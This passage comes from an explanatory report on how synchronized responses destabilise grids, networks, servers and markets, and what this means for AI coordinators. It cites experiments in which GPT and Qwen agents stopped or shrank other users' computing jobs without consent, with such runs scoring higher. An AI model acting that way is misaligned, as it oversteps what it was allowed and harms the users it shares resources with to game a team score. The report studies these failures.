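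In the new version, thousands of agents took turns picking four of 48 new songs, reading the lyrics and deciding which to recommend. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. Five of the 13 models were reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. The other eight were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next 80B and three sizes of Gemma 3.

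Showing the counts shifted the models' recommendations away from the choices they made independently. On average, this shift was about nine times as large as among people in the original experiment, and four times as large when the most popular songs also appeared at the top of the list. The reasoning models shifted much less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

In 15 of 16 groups, people's choices later moved back towards the songs they liked independently, while the models' choices showed no consistent correction. Hashemi and colleagues call the comparison with humans loose because people listened to and downloaded the songs, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations.

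The models that Hansen and Lee tested as traders rarely herded unprompted, but they had a private hint to rely on and a calculation to make. Choosing a song has no correct answer, so popularity may influence that choice more. Agents choosing between suppliers or software packages could face either kind of decision.

### From small games to infrastructure

All the agents in the road game choose at the same moment and see the result before they choose again, which creates some of the synchronization. By contrast, drivers plug in their electric cars over several hours, so a charger that starts late could respond to those that started earlier. But real signals often arrive late, which can make swings worse. The server experiment included a delayed report, but its deadline came after four rounds, too soon to reveal long-running oscillations.

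All of the games also leave out the effect of earlier use on later demand. In the road game, for example, each morning starts with empty roads. But a battery that charged last night has less room tonight, and a house that missed an hour of heating will need more in the next. The games therefore cannot be used to estimate how large a rebound peak would be or how long it would last.

Congestion in the road game grows smoothly with the number of drivers, and an overload in the El Farol game ends with the round. In a power grid, however, equipment disconnects at certain thresholds, and one disconnection can trigger others, as happened in Spain and Portugal. The percentage of rounds with too much demand therefore does not estimate how often a grid would fail.

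The share of demand that agents control also matters. The road game with five agents among 20 players stayed balanced, but partly because people looked for the emptier road. Most household demand doesn't adjust in this way. The experiments also don't test a language model that sets a schedule once a day and leaves ordinary software to carry it out, or one agent that serves all the users.

Experiments with small groups may also understate the problem. Mori and Johnson use the same variance formula as for water heaters. With a correlation of 0.1 between each pair, the variance of demand is 1.3 times what it would be for independent agents in a group of four, and about 101 times in a group of 1,000. The largest group sharing a limited resource in these experiments had 50 agents, and nobody has measured whether the correlation stays the same in a population of thousands.

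## Staggering, damping and halting synchronized responses

Operators can break up a synchronized response by changing when agents act, how strongly they respond, what they know, or whether they may act. A change that remedies a sudden jump in demand can make an oscillation worse.

### Random delays

If 143,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each start when a cheap rate begins at midnight, demand jumps by 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large power station. If each charger instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes, about 240 start every second and demand climbs by 100 megawatts a minute. Random variation barely affects this ramp. After five minutes, the number of chargers running typically differs from the expected half by about 190, or 1.3 megawatts.

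In Great Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require such a delay. A home charger normally waits a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate, and it draws a new time on each occasion so that no household is always last. Chargers must also be capable of waiting up to 1,800 seconds and must accept remote changes to the maximum delay. A half-hour spread would reduce the ramp in the example to 33 megawatts a minute.

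The same regulations give chargers default charging hours outside the weekday peaks, which they define as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. Without the random delay, these defaults could make many cars start charging together at 10 p.m. Owners can cancel the delay, and it does not apply while a charger is providing fast response services to the grid. The official legislation website still shows the rule in its original wording. Nobody appears to have published measurements of the rule's effect on demand.

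The delay makes drivers wait only five minutes on average, but it does not lower the peak. If every car in the example charges for two hours, all of them are charging from 12:10 to 2:00 a.m., and demand still reaches 1 gigawatt.

The delay also does not weaken the chargers' response to a price. In an hourly version of the linear price model, the chargers would act on the old price for an average of five minutes in every hour, which raises the highest stable loop gain only from 1 to 1.2.

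In a faster loop, the same delay can cause oscillations. Suppose a fleet of batteries continuously corrects a grid imbalance, removing 10% of what remains each second. Without delay, the imbalance fades. If each battery responds after its own random delay, the swings grow once the longest delay passes a limit of about 49 seconds, according to the model from the shower example. If all the batteries had the same delay, the limit would be about 16 seconds. Random delays are therefore safer than a uniform one, but ten minutes would be far too long, which is a good reason to exempt fast response services from the British rule.

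### How the ARPANET limited its response

An oscillating loop needs a weaker response. In 1987, engineers weakened the response in the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. Its computers, called nodes, passed packets of data to one another over links of limited capacity. From May 1979, each node averaged the delay on each of its links over ten seconds and reported significant changes to all the other nodes, which then recalculated their fastest routes.

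In light traffic, the delay depended mostly on the link itself, so the last report was a good guide to the next few seconds. In heavy traffic, it depended mostly on how many packets were queueing, which changed as soon as the nodes chose new routes.

*The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) describes two regions joined by two equal links, A and B. If most traffic uses A, the nodes receive a report of long delays there and switch to B. The next reports show long delays on B, and the traffic moves back. At any moment, half the capacity between the regions is idle. The nodes moved together because they treated routing reports as urgent, and each report crossed the network long before the next one was sent.

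Large differences in the values reported for links made the swings worse. On a network with links of different speeds, a busy slow link could be rated 127 times worse than an idle fast one. A route through 127 idle fast links could therefore rate as well as a direct connection over the busy slow link.

Staggering the nodes' decisions was not practical because each packet carried only its destination, and every node on the way chose the next link. If some nodes had updated their routes later than others, packets could have travelled in loops.

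The engineers instead changed the cost that nodes reported for each link. For a standard link, the new cost stayed constant until the link was about half full, then rose to at most three times its minimum. Traffic would therefore take at most two extra links to avoid a busy one. The new cost also took earlier measurements into account and could change by only slightly more than half the minimum cost from one report to the next. A newly connected link started at its highest cost so that traffic would move onto it gradually.

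Khanna and Zinky calculated the effect for an average link, using the network's July 1987 layout and traffic. If the link would normally be 75% full, the old method would give it the cost of four ordinary links and drive away more than 90% of its traffic, while the new method would give it the cost of two and drive away less than 30%. They describe this as a change in the routing algorithm's gain.

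Between May and August 1987, the average round trip for a packet fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds, even though traffic grew by 13%. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's benefit, because the shortest available routes for the August traffic were 18% shorter. But the network also dropped far fewer packets immediately after the change, which supports the view that smaller swings were the main reason for the improvement.

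In exchange for this stability, packets no longer always took the fastest route. Under heavy load, the network diverted packets that had a slightly longer alternative and left the busy link to the rest. The network also adapted more slowly, because a link's cost took about four reports to rise from its minimum to its maximum. The nodes still recalculated their routes simultaneously, and smaller oscillations could continue. The new method also worked poorly when a few large flows made up most of the traffic, because all the packets between two nodes still had to take the same route.

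### Old information and random choice

Sending tasks to servers based on old reports creates a similar problem. *How Useful is Old Information?* (Mitzenmacher, 2000) analyses a system in which tasks arrive at random and are assigned to servers using a list of queue lengths. The list is accurate when it appears but stays unchanged until the next update.

Suppose 100 servers can each complete one task a second, 90 tasks arrive every second, and the list of queue lengths is updated every ten seconds. If ten servers have empty queues when the list appears, and every task goes to one of them, those ten receive 900 tasks before the next update. Each gets 90 tasks but can complete only ten. The other 90 servers receive nothing, so many of them will have short queues on the next list. Mitzenmacher calls this "herd behavior" and compares it to shoppers rushing to a newly opened supermarket checkout.

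Choosing at random prevents the rush but ignores useful information. In Mitzenmacher's model, when servers are busy 90% of the time, tasks sent to random servers take on average ten times as long to finish as the work itself, because some queues grow long while other servers are idle.

A better method is to pick two servers at random and use the one with the shorter listed queue. In the example, about 19% of tasks would have at least one of the ten empty servers among their two choices. Those servers would receive about 17 tasks each over ten seconds, and the others about eight. Servers with shorter listed queues still receive more work, but no server can receive more than about twice the average, however short its listed queue is.

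In simulations with 100 servers, this method gave the shortest average times over a wide range of update intervals. Always choosing the shortest listed queue was best with current information, but after even a short delay it became worse than choosing at random, especially when the servers were busy. Picking the best of three servers instead of two often made things worse, because more tasks converged on the same queues. With very old information, choosing at random was best. The general pattern also held with eight servers.

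A central system can do better still by adding each new task to the list as soon as the task is assigned. The builders of TranSend, a distributed computing system, used roughly this method after periodic updates had caused rapid oscillations in its queues. The method requires every program to use and update the same record, which may be difficult for a worldwide service. *Balanced allocation* (2026) notes that load balancers for such services still have to work with possibly stale information.

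Sampling two servers has a drawback when information is fresh, since a task may miss an idle server outside its sample. It also depends on each program choosing its sample independently. Programs that used the same random number would all sample the same two servers, much as some language-model agents acted alike when they received the same code. No method of choosing servers can help if tasks arrive faster than all the servers together can complete them.

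Programs also have an incentive to break the rule. If almost all other programs check only two servers, one that checks the whole list can often find a shorter queue. The advantage disappears if many programs do the same.

### Different signals for different agents

Another way to prevent a rush is to give agents different information. Mitzenmacher tested this with tasks that received lists of queue lengths from different times. When every list was a fixed number of seconds old, always choosing the shortest queue again caused herding. When the age varied randomly around the same average, tasks arriving together had different lists and chose differently. Average times fell sharply for all the strategies that used the lists.

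Ages spread between zero and twice the average worked much better than ages spread between half and one and a half times the average. The benefit therefore probably came partly from giving some tasks almost current information, as well as from the differences between tasks.

This resembles the road experiment in which warning only some drivers worked better than warning all of them. In both cases, some agents receive worse information than others. Users may object if an operator deliberately gives them an older report or a less helpful message, particularly if the same users are always chosen. Random selection would spread the disadvantage across users over time.

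Giving customers different price schedules could also spread demand. In the charger example, half the cars could get a cheap rate from midnight and the other half from 2 a.m. If each car charged for two hours, the peak would be 500 megawatts rather than 1 gigawatt. Unlike the ten-minute delay, this lowers the peak, but neighbours would pay different prices at the same moment, and some drivers would have to wait two hours. The schedules would also have to account for local lines, since a street whose households were all in the same group would see no benefit.

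If prices respond to demand, dividing users into two groups may not prevent oscillations. Each group can still overreact to a price change at its own time, and the operator needs to know how strongly each will respond.

### Price limits and trading pauses

After the flash crash, US regulators introduced simple halts for individual shares, then replaced them with a system called limit up-limit down. The new rules took effect in stages from April 2013 and became permanent in 2019. They prevent trades too far from a reference price, usually the average over the previous five minutes.

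For most large companies' shares, the limits during most of the day are 5% above and below the reference price. A share with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If sellers are offering it at $23.75 and no buyer will pay that much, those offers must be filled or withdrawn within 15 seconds. Otherwise, trading pauses for at least five minutes. The exchange that lists the share then holds an auction to set a single price for the orders that have built up.

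The 15 seconds give buyers time to respond before a full pause becomes necessary. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), only about 11% of these events led to a pause in 2025. There were still 10,763 pauses that year, 22.5% more than in 2024.

Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found that prices tended to return to their earlier range after a pause. This suggests that many pauses followed a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers rather than a lasting change in value. However, exchanges cancelled no fewer trades than under the earlier halts. One aim of the new system was to reduce trades at clearly wrong prices, though cancellations are an imperfect measure of these.

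### 24 August 2015

The system faced a severe test on the morning of 24 August 2015, after falls in markets around the world. An SEC research note, summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, reports that SPY opened 5.2% below its previous close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40, it had risen above its opening price.

The fall and recovery set off 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of assets but trade like a single share. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

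Arbitrage normally keeps an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings, but it becomes difficult when traders cannot buy or sell those holdings. Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of ten shares. Five are trading and have fallen by 6%. If the other five have not changed in value, the fund has lost 3%. If they would fall by 12% once trading began, it has lost 9%. A trader who cannot tell which figure is right will offer a low price for the fund or stay out of the market.

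Many shares were in this position because the New York Stock Exchange opened them partly by hand, which took longer on a volatile day. By 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it listed, although their shares could trade elsewhere. Once trading in some ETFs paused too, traders lost a means of hedging other funds. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* quotes the SEC's chair as saying that some funds appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings.

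Late openings and halts only partly explain the extreme price swings. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 had them too, even though all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that pauses were seven times as likely in the quarter of ETFs with the largest jumps in trading volume as in the quarter with the smallest. They were five times as likely in the quarter with the largest falls in liquidity. Heavy selling and a lack of buyers therefore probably caused many of the first pauses, and the pauses then made it harder to find the right price.

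The rules for restarting trading added to the difficulty. ICI, which represents US investment funds, argued that the halts worked but that exchanges had not coordinated their reopening rules. Its members had an interest in blaming the rules rather than the design of their funds, but regulators later changed the rules for similar reasons.

An auction could set a price only within limits called collars. Suppose a fund worth $95 had fallen to $80 before a pause, and the collar capped the reopening price at $84. With limits of 10% around $84, the fund could rise only to $92.40 before another possible pause. If an auction failed to match enough orders, other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes without an auction price from the main exchange.

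Under changes the SEC approved in January 2017, other exchanges must normally wait to resume trading a paused share until the main exchange has reopened it and new price limits are in force. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) lists fewer repeated pauses among the aims. Exchanges with electronic auctions also agreed to widen their price collars every five minutes while a pause continues (NYSE, *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12*). This gives the auction a better chance of reaching a realistic price, but investors may have to wait longer to trade.

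A separate safeguard pauses the whole US stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%. It did not take effect on 24 August because the published index fell by only 5.2%. For shares that had not yet opened in New York, the index still used Friday's closing prices. The SEC calculated from live trades that SPY's holdings had lost as much as 8% of their value, so an up-to-date index would probably have triggered the pause. It is uncertain whether a pause would have helped, because the market began to recover within minutes without it.

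Trading pauses hurt investors who need to sell, and those who sold just before a pause may have accepted a price that soon proved far too low. Pauses also don't reduce borrowing or crowded positions. If funds still have to sell when trading resumes, their orders wait for the auction. The auction can match those orders at one price, whereas heat pumps that restart after an interruption add to demand.

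Regulators chose price limits without automatic pauses for overnight trading, which US exchanges were due to begin on 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets the overnight limits at 20% for most shares. The listing exchange can still halt trading in a share, which then stays halted until the overnight session ends. Fewer people trade at night, so the SEC preferred to wait until more buyers and sellers were likely to be present before restarting trading.

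A power grid cannot stop for five minutes while operators look for a new price, but an operator can refuse to let devices start. Suppose ten homes share a 25-kilowatt transformer and are using 6 kilowatts at midnight, when four 7-kilowatt car chargers are due to start. If the operator lets only two chargers run at once, demand peaks at 20 kilowatts instead of 34. If each car needs two hours, the last two finish at 4 a.m. instead of 2 a.m., and the operator has to decide whose cars go first.

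## What these dynamics predict for infrastructure steered by one AI coordinator

An operator that lets only two cars on a street charge at a time already acts as a coordinator. Companies now steer hundreds of thousands of devices, and some use AI to do so. No single AI system yet runs a whole power grid or road network, so predictions about such a system must be based on arithmetic, simulations and experience with smaller systems.

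### Three designs

A coordinator can broadcast one price, forecast or recommendation to all devices, or it can instruct each device separately, so that one car charges at 1 a.m. and the car next door at 3 a.m. Devices can also act alike without a coordinator, when separate operators happen to use the same AI model.

| Mechanism | One broadcast signal | Individual instructions | Separate operators, same model |
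|---|---|---|---|
| Devices respond alike to one input | Yes | Only if the instructions are alike | Yes, if the operators' data are similar |
| Swings between signal and response | Yes | Only if the coordinator misjudges its own effect or uses old data | Yes, and no operator knows the total response |
| Rebound after an interruption | Yes | Yes, unless the coordinator staggers the release | Yes |
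| Copying | Only if devices have data on one another | No | Only if operators have data on one another |
| One fault with wide effects | A wrong signal | A wrong set of instructions | A flaw in the shared model |

A coordinator that broadcasts one signal to every device still has most of the problems of real-time pricing and the two-road game. A better AI system can choose a better signal, but identical devices with a fixed rule will still all pick the same hour.

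A coordinator can use individual instructions to keep devices from all acting at the same time, by dividing them between hours. These instructions do not remove the backlog of heating or charging that builds up during an interruption. A company that tells every battery to discharge at seven is still broadcasting in practice, even if each battery gets its own message.

Operators who share a model have no common plan, and their judgements are not independent. Ezaki and colleagues point out that agents with identical prompts in the server experiment all draw their choices from the same set of probabilities. A better prompt can change those probabilities, but it cannot guarantee that six agents choose one server and two choose the other. Real operators would have different customers and data, so their choices would probably be less alike than the agents' choices in the experiment.

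### Coordinators in 2026

The largest existing coordinators are virtual power plants, which combine batteries, thermostats, heat pumps and other devices so that a grid operator can use them like a power station. Heatmap's *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of 37.5 gigawatts in North America, spread over roughly 2,000 virtual power plants that average only about 19 megawatts each.

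Some companies plan to operate at a much larger scale. Google and the operator Voltus intend to add 1 gigawatt within three or four years in PJM's territory, which includes Virginia. In June 2026 Sunrun, Tesla and Renew Home announced an agreement to supply up to 16.8 gigawatts (ESS News, *Sunrun, Tesla, Renew Home announce plans for 16.8 GW virtual power plant*, 2026). The three companies would share the work of supplying this planned capacity. Renew Home, which started with smart thermostats, has since renamed itself Everyday Electric and launched a "whole-home" service (Martucci, *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches ‘whole-home’ virtual power plant*, 2026).

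The capacity that devices deliver is a better guide to their present influence. Tesla's *What Is a Virtual Power Plant?* reports that California's virtual power plants delivered more than 535 megawatts in July 2025, nearly 500 of it from homes with Tesla batteries.

Charging platforms overlap with virtual power plants. Kraken (2025) announced that its software was using AI to coordinate more than 2 gigawatts across 500,000 electric cars, batteries and heat pumps, or about 4 kilowatts each. If all of them started at once, the jump in demand would equal two thirds of the continental European grid's 3 gigawatts of fast reserves.

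Navigation apps are the closest thing to a coordinator on the roads. An app calculates a route for each driver, but drivers who make the same trip at the same time often get the same route, so the result resembles a broadcast. The app's effect on a road depends on the share of cars there that follow it, which can't be determined from its total number of users worldwide.

### How a safe trial can lead to an unstable system

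Suppose a coordinator broadcasts a signal every few minutes, and full participation would multiply any error by −2.5 at each step. A signal that is 10 units too high would lead to one that is 25 units too low. If only a share s of users take part and the others do not respond, the multiplier is

−2.5s

and errors die away only if s is below 40%.

The table shows how an error of 100 megawatts changes over five steps. The last column covers the case where a new random disturbance arrives at every step. It compares the typical size of the errors with their size if nobody responded to the signal.

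| Share taking part | Multiplier | Error after five steps (megawatts) | Typical error compared with no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.25 | −0.1 | 1.03 times |
| 20% | −0.5 | −3 | 1.15 times |
| 30% | −0.75 | −24 | 1.5 times |
| 38% | −0.95 | −77 | 3.2 times |
| 45% | −1.125 | −180 | Grows without limit |

A trial with 10% of users would look safe, since the errors are only 3% larger than when no users respond. Even at 30%, an operator might attribute the extra variation to the weather. The errors then more than double between 30% and 38%.

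To detect the risk during the trial, the operator has to measure the multiplier rather than wait for visible swings. At 10% participation, an error of 100 megawatts leads to one of −25 megawatts at the next step, so the multiplier is −0.25. The expected multiplier at full participation is ten times that, or −2.5. In a noisy system, the operator can estimate the multiplier from the correlation between successive errors, which equals it in this model.

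This extrapolation assumes that later users will respond like the first ones. Early users may be more flexible than later ones, which would make the real threshold higher. The threshold is lower if other demand also reacts to the signal. Suppose the people outside the scheme would multiply errors by −0.5 if they made up the whole population. The combined multiplier is then −2.5s − 0.5(1 − s), which reaches −1 when only 25% take part.

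Two companies can also cross the threshold together without knowing it. If each has 25% of users and broadcasts the same market price, each could calculate a harmless multiplier of −0.625 for its own customers, but the combined multiplier is −1.25. On a day when scarce supplies make the price twice as sensitive to demand, the −2.5 becomes −5, and the safe share falls to 20%.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

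A coordinator can make a forecast wrong by broadcasting it. If an app predicts a traffic jam and drivers avoid the road, the jam may never form. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Such a forecast can also make itself come true. In one of the paper's examples, a bank judges an applicant to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

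The usual response to changing conditions is to retrain the forecasting model on newer data. But the newer data reflect people's reactions to the previous model. Perdomo and colleagues write the process as

θ(t + 1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people act on the model's predictions, and the loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model.

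They prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The loss must curve upwards around its lowest point by at least γ, so that a slightly wrong model is clearly worse than the best one. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle, though it still could.

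When the forecast is a single number and the loss is squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. This means the outcome must move by less than the forecast did, which is equivalent to a loop gain below one.

Suppose a trip takes 40 minutes when the forecast is also 40, and each extra minute in the forecast keeps enough drivers away to shorten the trip by half a minute. A forecast of 50 then leads to a trip of 35 minutes. The operator retrains on that result and forecasts 35, which leads to a trip of 42.5 minutes. Retraining again leads to a trip of 38.75 minutes, and the forecasts eventually settle at 40. If each extra minute shortened the trip by 1.5 minutes instead, a forecast of 50 would lead to trips of 25, 62.5 and then 6.25 minutes, each further from 40 than the last.

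Some systems have no stable forecast. In an example from the same paper, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The El Farol bar has a similar problem when everyone believes the forecast.

A stable forecast may also describe a bad situation. Most agents in the two-road game stayed on a crowded road, so a forecaster who predicted a 95-minute trip there every morning would have been right. Accurate forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a coordinator is managing traffic well.

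Smaller corrections can help when forecasts defeat themselves. If the operator in the 1.5-minute example moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest result, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ½(1 + 1.5), or −0.25, so an error of 10 minutes becomes −2.5 and then about 0.6. If the forecast fulfilled itself with the same strength, the error would still grow by a quarter at each step under the halfway rule.

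Any fixed degree of caution can fail if enough forecasters influence the outcome. Under the halfway rule, errors grow once the combined effect exceeds three minutes for each minute of forecast. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove a similar result for several forecasters who learn from the same outcome, such as hedge funds whose trades move the prices they predict. Sufficiently cautious learning converges for a given amount of influence. But for any fixed learning rate, a large enough combined influence can in some cases make the forecasts chaotic, so that tiny initial differences lead to very different forecasts later.

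The model is simplified and assumes that influence adds up linearly, so it doesn't give a threshold for a real market. It does show that a firm that causes no trouble when it enters a small market can contribute to instability as others join, even if its own method stays the same.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the retraining of language models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that algorithms that minimize regret, the gap between their loss and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, are stable without the earlier conditions on curvature and sensitivity. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes other work that accounts for people losing trust after wrong forecasts. Drivers who lose trust in a bad app respond less to it, which could reduce the swings but also makes the app less useful.

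### Two stable loops that are unstable together

Electric cars link the power grid to the roads, so a coordinator could pass separate tests on each and still cause swings. For example, a charging site might publish its electricity price and a forecast of the waiting time. If the price is too high, fewer cars come, and the next price is too low. A forecast wait that is too long also keeps cars away, so the next forecast is too short. If each signal's next error is −0.6 times its own last error, with both errors expressed as percentages of their normal levels, either loop settles quickly by itself.

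But a high price also shortens the queue, and a forecast of a long queue also reduces demand for electricity. Suppose each signal passes −0.5 of its error to the other:

next price error = −0.6 × price error − 0.5 × waiting-time error

next waiting-time error = −0.5 × price error − 0.6 × waiting-time error

The part common to both errors is multiplied by −1.1 at each step, so it changes sign and grows. The difference between the two errors is multiplied by −0.1, so it soon disappears and leaves only the growing swings.

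If the price starts 10% too high and the waiting time is correct, the price error is −6% and the waiting-time error is −5% at the next step. Over the following three steps, the errors are 6.1% and 6%, then both −6.7%, then both 7.3%. The price error is smaller than the original 10% until the eighth step, so the system would appear to be settling in a short test.

The growth depends on the links in both directions. If the price affected the waiting time but not the reverse, the multiplier would return to −0.6. Weakening one link can also stop the growth. With −0.5 in one direction and −0.3 in the other, the multiplier is about −0.99, just inside the limit. If all four effects grow in proportion to a coordinator's share of cars, the two loops together become unstable at a share of 91%, although each loop alone would be stable even at 100%.

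Alizadeh, Wai and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Pricing to Manage Electric Vehicles in Coupled Power and Transportation Networks*, simulated such a pair. One operator sets electricity prices at each charging site, assuming that cars will charge where they did in the last period. The other sets road tolls and charging-site fees, and takes the electricity prices as given. About 22,600 electric cars per period drive from Davis, California, to San Jose or Mountain View and can charge at four sites along the way or before they leave.

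The system alternates between two patterns. When electricity costs $57.38 per megawatt-hour everywhere, cars draw 57 megawatt-hours at the Fairfield site and 7 at Winters. In response, the electricity operator raises the price at Fairfield to $66.59 and cuts it at Winters to $54.50. Charging then falls to 44 megawatt-hours at Fairfield and rises to 16 at Winters, the prices return to $57.38, and the cycle repeats.

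This is an extreme version of the two-loop example, because all of the instability comes from the links. In the simulation, total costs stay within about 0.1% of the best possible level despite the swings, and average travel time hardly changes. With more cars, however, the same pricing method could draw them to places where the power lines are already full, forcing the operator to cut off some demand. Alizadeh and colleagues support their claim of endless oscillation with this numerical example and do not prove it in general.

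The oscillation disappears when the operators set prices together. In a simulation with 25,000 cars, they exchanged provisional prices and charging plans until they agreed, which took about 100 rounds. Neither had to reveal its detailed data to the other. Agreeing beforehand would also avoid testing each provisional price on real drivers.

Other models include further links between roads and grids. In *Online Prediction-Assisted Safe Reinforcement Learning for Electric Vehicle Charging Station Recommendation* (2024), charging stations reduce their power when the local voltage is too low, so cars take longer to charge and queues lengthen. *Optimal Operation of Interdependent Power Systems and Electrified Transportation Networks* (2017) found that fixed electricity prices, which don't adjust to the grid's reaction to charging, worsened the operation of both networks.

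*Braess' Paradoxes in Coupled Power and Transportation Systems* (Mou and Qin, 2025) shows that expanding a road or a power line can leave both networks worse off. For instance, a new power line might lower the price at one charging station and draw more cars onto a congested road. That paper and *A Coupled V2G Equilibrium Model of Electric Vehicle and Power System Interactions* (2026), which also lets cars sell power back to the grid, both calculate the state in which no driver could gain by changing plans. This calculation does not show whether prices and traffic would ever settle into that state.

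### The case for a coordinator

Many of these problems arise because each participant responds to a signal without allowing for everyone else's response. A coordinator with a good model of that response can allow for it. In the example where each extra minute in the forecast shortens the trip by 1.5 minutes, the coordinator could calculate that 40 minutes is the only forecast that comes true and publish it without retraining.

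A coordinator can do more by giving each agent its own instructions. In the two-road game, it could send 25 drivers to each road, for an average trip of 60 minutes. In the server experiment, it could complete all eight jobs by sending six to one server and two to the other. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that agents choosing independently would complete an average of 7.29 jobs if each knew the capacities and tried to get its own job done.

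Experiments with AI agents also favour a coordinator, at least in small groups. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It used five models and 77 scenarios in which users competed for a computing budget, a place in a queue for merging code, a clinic's appointments, or a shared order or booking. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when agents in the teams could exchange messages.

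| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic appointments | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the shared orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did.

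The teams did not fail mainly because their agents all did the same thing. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to 16 agents. GPT and Qwen agents interfered with others, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a team can get a good total score while treating individual users unfairly.

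More communication did not reliably help. In the runs that allowed a comparison, Claude Opus 5 teams at the clinic succeeded 81.0% of the time when agents could not message one another and 69.5% of the time when they could. Agents without messaging could still use shared patient notes and the calendar.

Clear rules helped more. When Paliskara and colleagues told every clinic agent to book urgent patients for the same day and to act on information from other callers, the team's success rate rose to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator appears to have worked without these instructions, so the comparison is uneven. With the computing budget, teams of four and eight also beat the coordinator once they had a leader told to rank jobs by value. Part of the coordinator's advantage therefore came from having someone set priorities, which does not require one agent to do all the work.

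These experiments involved at most 52 agents, and the coordinator received every user's request directly. A company with half a million devices has to infer many of its customers' needs. Even with full information, the coordinator got only 64% of the possible value from the computing budget with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.

### How a coordinator can make matters worse

A coordinator that misjudges the response to its signals can create the swings it was supposed to prevent. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts too high. The coordinator expects each extra dollar on the price to cut demand by 10 megawatts, so it raises the price by $10. If the true figure is 25 megawatts, demand ends up 150 megawatts too low, and the next correction makes it 225 megawatts too high.

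In general, the error is multiplied by

1 − actual response/predicted response

so it grows whenever the actual response is more than twice the prediction. Overestimating the response is safer. If the model predicted 50 megawatts per dollar, the error would halve at each step.

Growth in the number of users can cause such a mistake by itself. A coordinator that measured the response when it had 10% of users, and never updated the figure, would become unstable once it had more than 20%. This limit is lower than the 40% in the earlier example because the coordinator here tries to remove the whole error at every step, and makes larger corrections than its growing fleet needs. Regular retraining would reduce the danger if it kept pace with the growth.

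Individual instructions reduce guesswork because the coordinator has a record of what each device should do. The coordinator still needs to know whether devices comply. Drivers in the Alberta charging experiment rarely overrode the app, but those who disliked it could leave.

Old data can be as harmful as a wrong model. Suppose a coordinator measures an imbalance every minute and corrects all of it. With current data, the imbalance disappears in one step. If each measurement is a minute old, an imbalance that has stood at 100 megawatts for two minutes becomes 0, −100, −100, 0, 100 and 100 over the next six minutes, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The imbalance fades only if the coordinator corrects less than the full measured amount each time, or less than about 62% of it if the data are two minutes old.

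A coordinator can avoid much of this by subtracting the corrections it has already ordered, much as TranSend did with its queues. That works only if devices follow their instructions and little else changes in the meantime.

An agent that acts quickly may still be working from outdated information. Paliskara and colleagues tested teams of agents on orders and bookings that included a special request. The request was sent to the agent that completed the purchase in 94 to 99% of completed team runs, but it was in the text that agent was working from in only 47 to 67%. They then reran failed Claude Opus 5 cases with and without a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. The request succeeded in 73% of reruns with the check and 46% without it.

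The third danger is a single error that affects every device. Suppose 100 operators each forecast demand for their own customers, with a typical error of 10 megawatts. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the typical total error is 100 megawatts. If one coordinator makes the same 10-megawatt error for every group of customers, the total error is 1,000 megawatts. If the operators use the same model, their total error would fall in between. With a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of errors, the variance formula for the water heaters gives 330 megawatts.

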